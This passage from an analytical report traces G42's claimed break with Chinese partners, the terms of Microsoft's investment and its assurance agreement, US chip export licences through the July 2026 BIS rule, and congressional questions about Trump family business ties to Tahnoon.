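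On 10 July, two days after Bloomberg's story about Lunate, two Republican committee chairmen wrote to Jake Sullivan. Michael McCaul led the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar had succeeded Gallagher at the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They asked for a National Intelligence Council assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese party, army and state (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They wanted the results before any technology went to G42, and a briefing before the Microsoft deal moved to its second phase, which involved advanced chips.

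The chairmen alleged that G42 and its affiliates still "maintain active ties" to Chinese-linked entities, including some working to evade American sanctions and export controls. They did not name those entities or mention Lunate. They also noted that the UAE's president had visited Beijing at the end of May and had reportedly discussed cooperation on AI. The letter is good evidence that senior members of Congress did not accept that the break was complete, but it gives outsiders little new evidence about G42. No assessment of the kind they requested is public.

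A dispute over access followed within days. Select committee staff from both parties had planned to meet G42 and Emirati officials during a trip to the region on 16–19 July. Alper reported for Reuters that the UAE cancelled the meetings. An unnamed committee spokesperson said that the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, had "personally intervened" and cited the chairmen's letter. Saudi officials, by contrast, had been "very eager" to meet the group.

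The UAE embassy told Reuters that there had been "a miscommunication" and that it had learned of the visit only shortly before the staff were due to arrive. It said it had met many of the committee's members and staff in recent months and briefed the committee regularly. G42 referred questions to the Emirati government.

The spokesperson worked for a committee that was already critical of the deal, and the embassy had reason to play down a refusal. The embassy's explanation does not address the claim that the ambassador had complained about the letter. But the UAE was letting in other American visitors. Several other congressional staff delegations had visited in the weeks before, according to a Republican aide quoted by TechCentral, and the CSIS group toured its data centre three months later.

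G42 had answered the earlier allegations from Congress by saying that a worldwide network of partnerships was "standard practice among global technology companies", Export Compliance Daily reported. Xiao was more conciliatory at GITEX in October 2024, saying that he understood why the United States wanted to protect its technology and that the UAE had shown "how transparent we are".

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

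Jingdong Industrials, the JD.com subsidiary, listed its shares in Hong Kong in December 2025, but the published accounts do not show what became of 42XFund's stake. Liao (2025), in *JD.Com’s Supply Chain Unit Jingdong Industrials Clears Hong Kong IPO Hearing*, reported that the company's prospectus named the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and the Abu Dhabi government among its shareholders. Caixin Global (2025) reported that funds linked to Mubadala, which had invested in the same 2023 round, were still major shareholders. Abu Dhabi's state investors evidently stayed in the company. Liao's partial list includes neither 42XFund nor Lunate, so the fund may have sold its shares, kept them or passed them to another Abu Dhabi investor.

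Senate Banking Democrats wrote in 2026 that G42 had reportedly tried to "obfuscate its ties to Beijing" by moving its Chinese holdings to a new firm. Their only source for this was a July 2024 Bloomberg story about Lunate, which reported the transfer and the questions it raised but did not establish that G42 meant to hide anything.

American regulators also looked at G42's Chinese ties after the announced break. When the chipmaker Cerebras filed to go public in 2024, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, investigated G42's minority stake. The committee was concerned that G42's relationships with Chinese technology companies could give Beijing access to advanced AI chips, EnterpriseAM reports. It cleared the investment in March 2025, after Cerebras converted G42's stake into non-voting shares with no influence over the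 board. The change limited G42's power over Cerebras, but the clearance does not show what the committee concluded about G42's remaining Chinese ties.

Washington had meanwhile become more relaxed about Tahnoon investing alongside ByteDance. In January 2026 MGX, the investment firm he chairs, took 15 percent of the new company that runs TikTok in the United States. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent, and the American and Chinese governments approved the deal, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX among top investors in new U.S. TikTok*. The deal was meant to reduce ByteDance's control, so it is not evidence that G42 broke its promise.

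Other Abu Dhabi institutions still seek Chinese partners in AI. In October 2026 the emirate's health regulator finished its first health and life sciences mission to China, with 32 meetings and site visits in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Its press release, *Abu Dhabi Health Delegation Concludes Inaugural Visit to China* (2026), lists AI and precision medicine among the fields where the regulator hopes to work with Chinese institutions.

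## What G42 got: Microsoft's investment and access to chips

On 16 April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The two companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund for developers. Axios pointed out that Microsoft would get much of its money back through G42's payments for Azure.

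G42 had little need for Microsoft's money, as its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, heads a sovereign wealth empire reportedly worth $1.5 trillion, according to CSIS. Access to American computing power mattered more. Microsoft would let G42 use the computing power in Microsoft's UAE data centre and sell Microsoft services that run on powerful AI chips, according to the New York Times report in Deccan Herald.

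Raimondo's demand that G42 choose sides helped make the deal possible, and the companies then worked out the security terms in detailed talks with the US government. Smith told the New York Times that Washington wanted to be sure "the most important technology is guarded by a trusted US company". Microsoft was an awkward choice for that role because, shortly before the announcement, a US cybersecurity review board had sharply criticised it over a hack in which Chinese attackers obtained data from top American officials.

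### The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement

The security terms are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a contract between Microsoft and G42. Each company gives assurances to its home government, but the two governments signed no agreement of their own in April 2024.

Neither company has published the text. The known terms come mainly from the New York Times report and from interviews that Microsoft executives gave Reuters in May 2024, which appeared in Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*. According to these accounts, G42 must:

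- stop using Huawei telecoms equipment;
- not use the technology for surveillance;
- get permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries;
- check the identity of customers who use Microsoft's technology;
- not let Chinese firms use that technology to train AI models;
- let Microsoft audit how it uses the technology.

If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft told Reuters that this would keep disputes out of the UAE's legal system and let Microsoft seize G42's assets in many countries. That is an advantage because G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. But the US government is not a party to the contract, so it presumably could not bring a claim. It would have to rely on Microsoft to punish a customer in which Microsoft owns shares, or use its own power over export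 licences.

The surveillance ban applies only to the technology G42 receives under the deal. G42's subsidiary Presight sells software to police forces, and the published accounts mention no term that would stop it from doing that work with other tools.

Outsiders do not know the size of the penalties, how often Microsoft carries out audits or how the contract defines a Chinese firm. CSIS, whose researchers saw some G42 documents, reports that G42 had voluntarily adopted more than 100 security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The researchers found no evidence against G42's claim that its security matched American commercial standards, but they doubted that those standards would be enough against state-sponsored hackers. A G42 executive complained to them that the cost of compliance was driving customers to less strict competitors.

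### The two phases

Raimondo told the New York Times that the agreement did not permit any transfer of AI models or GPUs. A month later, Smith told Reuters that the deal could move to a second phase, in which Microsoft might export advanced chips and model weights, the learned numbers that make an AI model work. The statements are compatible because in the first phase G42 would use computing power that Microsoft controlled, and Microsoft still needed a licence for any restricted chips it shipped. The companies had not yet negotiated the second phase, and Smith gave no firm timetable for it.

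Model weights were harder to protect, because anyone who copies them has the model. Smith said companies could not yet encrypt weights while a model was running, and that promising methods were at least a year away. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre with restricted access.

Commerce could refuse a licence for chips, but no regulation then restricted the export of AI models. Smith called the provisions for Raimondo's approval "informal", adding that with her "one knows pretty clearly whether she approves or rejects something". So her control over the model weights seems to have depended partly on Microsoft's willingness to ask for her approval.

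This arrangement troubled Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He told Reuters that Congress "still has not received a comprehensive briefing from the executive branch" and that he feared the deal lacked safeguards against Chinese espionage. Microsoft executives replied that they welcomed a debate on new rules and that the contract required G42 to follow American regulations as they changed. In a November 2025 account of its Emirati investments, Microsoft said it had consulted members and staff from both parties in both houses of Congress while drafting the agreement and had changed the text in response.

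McCaul's complaint was about the administration, so Microsoft's account does not contradict it. The account also does not name the lawmakers the company consulted. Private consultation may have improved the contract, but it did not let the rest of Congress or the public check it. In July 2024 the House China Select Committee, one of the deal's critics, said the deal "could be very positive for America" but warned that it might open a "backdoor" to China.

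Later events did not follow the two phases neatly. By November 2025 Microsoft was using its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. To run a model, a data centre needs a copy of its weights, so some weights had almost certainly reached the country, in facilities Microsoft controlled. Meanwhile, export licences allowed G42 to buy its own chips.

### Chip licences, 2024 and 2025

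The first licence to become public went to Microsoft. In late 2024, Axios reported that the US government had approved exports of advanced AI chips to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. One of its unnamed sources said the approval came in September, five months after Microsoft's investment in G42. Worries that China might get the technology had delayed the approval.

The conditions closely matched those worries. Microsoft had to keep out anyone working for an organisation on the Entity List or headquartered in China. Nobody could use the site to train models for people from China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

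Microsoft later disclosed that its licences under Biden had let it build up computing power in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips. The actual number of chips was lower, because some were newer H100s and H200s, each of which counts as more than one A100. Microsoft did not publish its conversion rates.

The Biden-era licences covered few chips compared with Microsoft's plans. Executives told the CSIS researchers that G42 and its data-centre subsidiary Khazna were building three sites for Microsoft with room for the equivalent of nearly 100,000 H100s. Even if an H100 counted as only one A100, the licences would have covered little more than a fifth of that capacity.

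In May 2025, President Trump's administration withdrew a Biden-era rule, not yet in force, that would have capped the number of chips the UAE could import. Days later, Trump and the UAE's president unveiled a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would lead the consortium building it, under a new framework between the two governments. A preliminary agreement provided for 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, according to Senate Banking Democrats.

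Actual licences came more slowly and covered far fewer chips. In September 2025, Commerce allowed Microsoft to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100 chips, this time as Nvidia GB300s. *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), an Associated Press article in Fortune, treated that figure as a count of physical chips, which overstates how many the licence covered.

G42 received its own approval on 19 November (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The U.S. Department of Commerce allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not spell out. Humain, a Saudi AI company, received the same allowance. G42's allowance was larger than the one Microsoft had received in September, despite the smaller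 number, because one GB300 is equivalent to several A100s.

Some in the American security establishment disliked the decision. Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE* quotes an unnamed former senior official as saying, "I don't think the UAE is going to be loyal to the US."

A licence also did not mean that the chips had been delivered. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, a critical analysis of the administration's policy, says only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42 by July 2026.

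In February 2026, G42 announced that it intended to develop a system to let Washington monitor the chips it was buying, by tracking them cryptographically and verifying their users. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that American policymakers would get "total transparency" about access to G42's computing clusters, according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026). The scheme was voluntary, and G42 had not yet built it. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee objected that a company wanting to buy more chips should not define the standards for monitoring them.

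### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, BIS stopped requiring G42 to obtain licences for advanced AI chips. The rule that made the change, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the UAE from two restricted country groups to group A:5, which includes close American allies.

Leaving the restricted groups would normally have ended the chip-licensing requirement for the whole country. BIS kept the requirement but exempted a list of buyers: UAE government agencies, eight American technology companies with their subsidiaries, and two Emirati companies, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42. Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need a licence unless BIS approves them. BIS also said it intended to look favourably on chip applications involving MGX, the investment firm Tahnoon chairs.

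G42 and Core42 have a weaker exemption than the American companies. It lets them import only advanced computing items without individual licences, and it expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Amazon, Microsoft and the others may also import certain security equipment and other controlled goods without individual licences, and their approval has no end date.

BIS explained that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply to keep their status. The rule does not define a US company. The automatic expiry also has no exception for the two if they do become American, so they would still seem to need a notice from BIS.

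A new application would go to the Commerce secretary, who has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule does not require the secretary to consult the Pentagon, where officials doubted in 2024 that G42 would break with China completely.

The exemption's security drawback is that licence conditions no longer apply. Just Security argues that those conditions had limited China's remote access to data centres in the UAE, and that the US government will now see less of what happens there. G42 must still comply with American controls on prohibited users and uses, such as the Entity List, but these do not obviously replace conditions on who may enter a data centre or use its chips from abroad. Talal Al Kaissi, now Core42's chief executive, took the opposite view, saying the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision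 to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

### Talks on American ownership

The expiry date gives G42 a strong reason to change its ownership. Within days of the rule, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Just Security cites a reported Emirati promise that G42 would become "mostly owned by U.S. investors".

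In September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new entity in the United States. G42 told Bloomberg that it does not comment on confidential discussions, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. By early December 2026, nobody had announced a sale.

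Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares in G42, so American investment alone has not been enough. A majority sale would go well beyond anything Raimondo is known to have asked for. She wanted G42 to drop its Chinese partners, but a majority sale could take control of the company away from Abu Dhabi. How much control Abu Dhabi lost would depend on the terms, and there is no public information about those.

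### Did the break with China open the door?

G42's break with China explains the early licences better than the later ones. Under Biden, officials pressed G42 to remove Huawei equipment, G42 began doing so, and Microsoft then received chips under conditions aimed at China. The CSIS researchers judged that the strategy had "for now, proven effective". Even then, the known licences went to Microsoft, which suggests the administration trusted an American operator more than it trusted G42's break with China.

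Under Trump, Emirati investment became a more explicit part of the bargain. The Associated Press linked the UAE's chip access to its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Just Security says the Commerce Department reportedly approved the November 2025 sales only after pressing the UAE to honour its investment promises.

Helberg still cited G42's record on China to defend the policy. He told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had severed its Chinese ties, TNW reports. He also said the UAE had worked to address concerns Washington raised about "various transactions involving China". American officials evidently still had such concerns, though he did not say which companies were involved.

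The official case for the 2026 rule does not mention G42's break with China. In the Federal Register, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites the UAE's help against Iran and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign there. It also cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its trade and investment, and its own export controls. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE had reaffirmed a commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

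The timing supports the Iran explanation. According to TNW, the Wall Street Journal reported that Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also connected the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Help in a war is a reason to reward the UAE, but it does not show that chips in G42's data centres are safe from China. Just Security found no visible new Emirati concessions on China in return for the rule.

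### The Trump family's business with Tahnoon

Democrats in Congress suspect another motive. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm, for about $500 million. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee say at least $187 million went to Trump family entities up front, and at least $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

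Senator Elizabeth Warren called the 2026 rule part of a "corrupt deal" in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). House Oversight Democrats have asked for a review of whether the stake influenced the decision to start approving chip licences.

Trump has denied knowing about the investment, and a World Liberty spokesperson said that neither he nor Witkoff was involved, according to Catenaa, a small news site. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the defence that Trump's assets are "in a trust managed by his children" and that there are no conflicts of interest. The trust is a weak defence because the family still profits and his son Eric reportedly signed the deal. Helberg addressed the chips more directly, saying the accusation wrongly assumed that the UAE could not have obtained the technology otherwise,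 since the United States wants to export AI chips.

Some evidence supports Helberg's argument. The Biden administration had already licensed chips for Microsoft's use in the UAE, and Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same allowance as G42 on the same day in November 2025. A stake held by an Emirati sheikh does not readily explain the Saudi approval. The 2026 rule is harder to defend this way, because it favoured the UAE over Saudi Arabia and named G42 specifically. Either the UAE's help against Iran or the business ties could explain the special treatment. The public evidence shows a serious conflict of interest, but it does not show that the investment bought the decision.

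Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, have asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for records that might settle the matter. Their August 2026 letter, described in *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests* (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026), asks whether the White House requested the change, whether the State, Energy and Defense departments agreed to it, and what the UAE had changed in its conduct towards China. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had testified in July that he took no part in conversations about the controls with World Liberty or the Trump family. He did not answer when Kamlager-Dove asked whether Lutnick had taken part.
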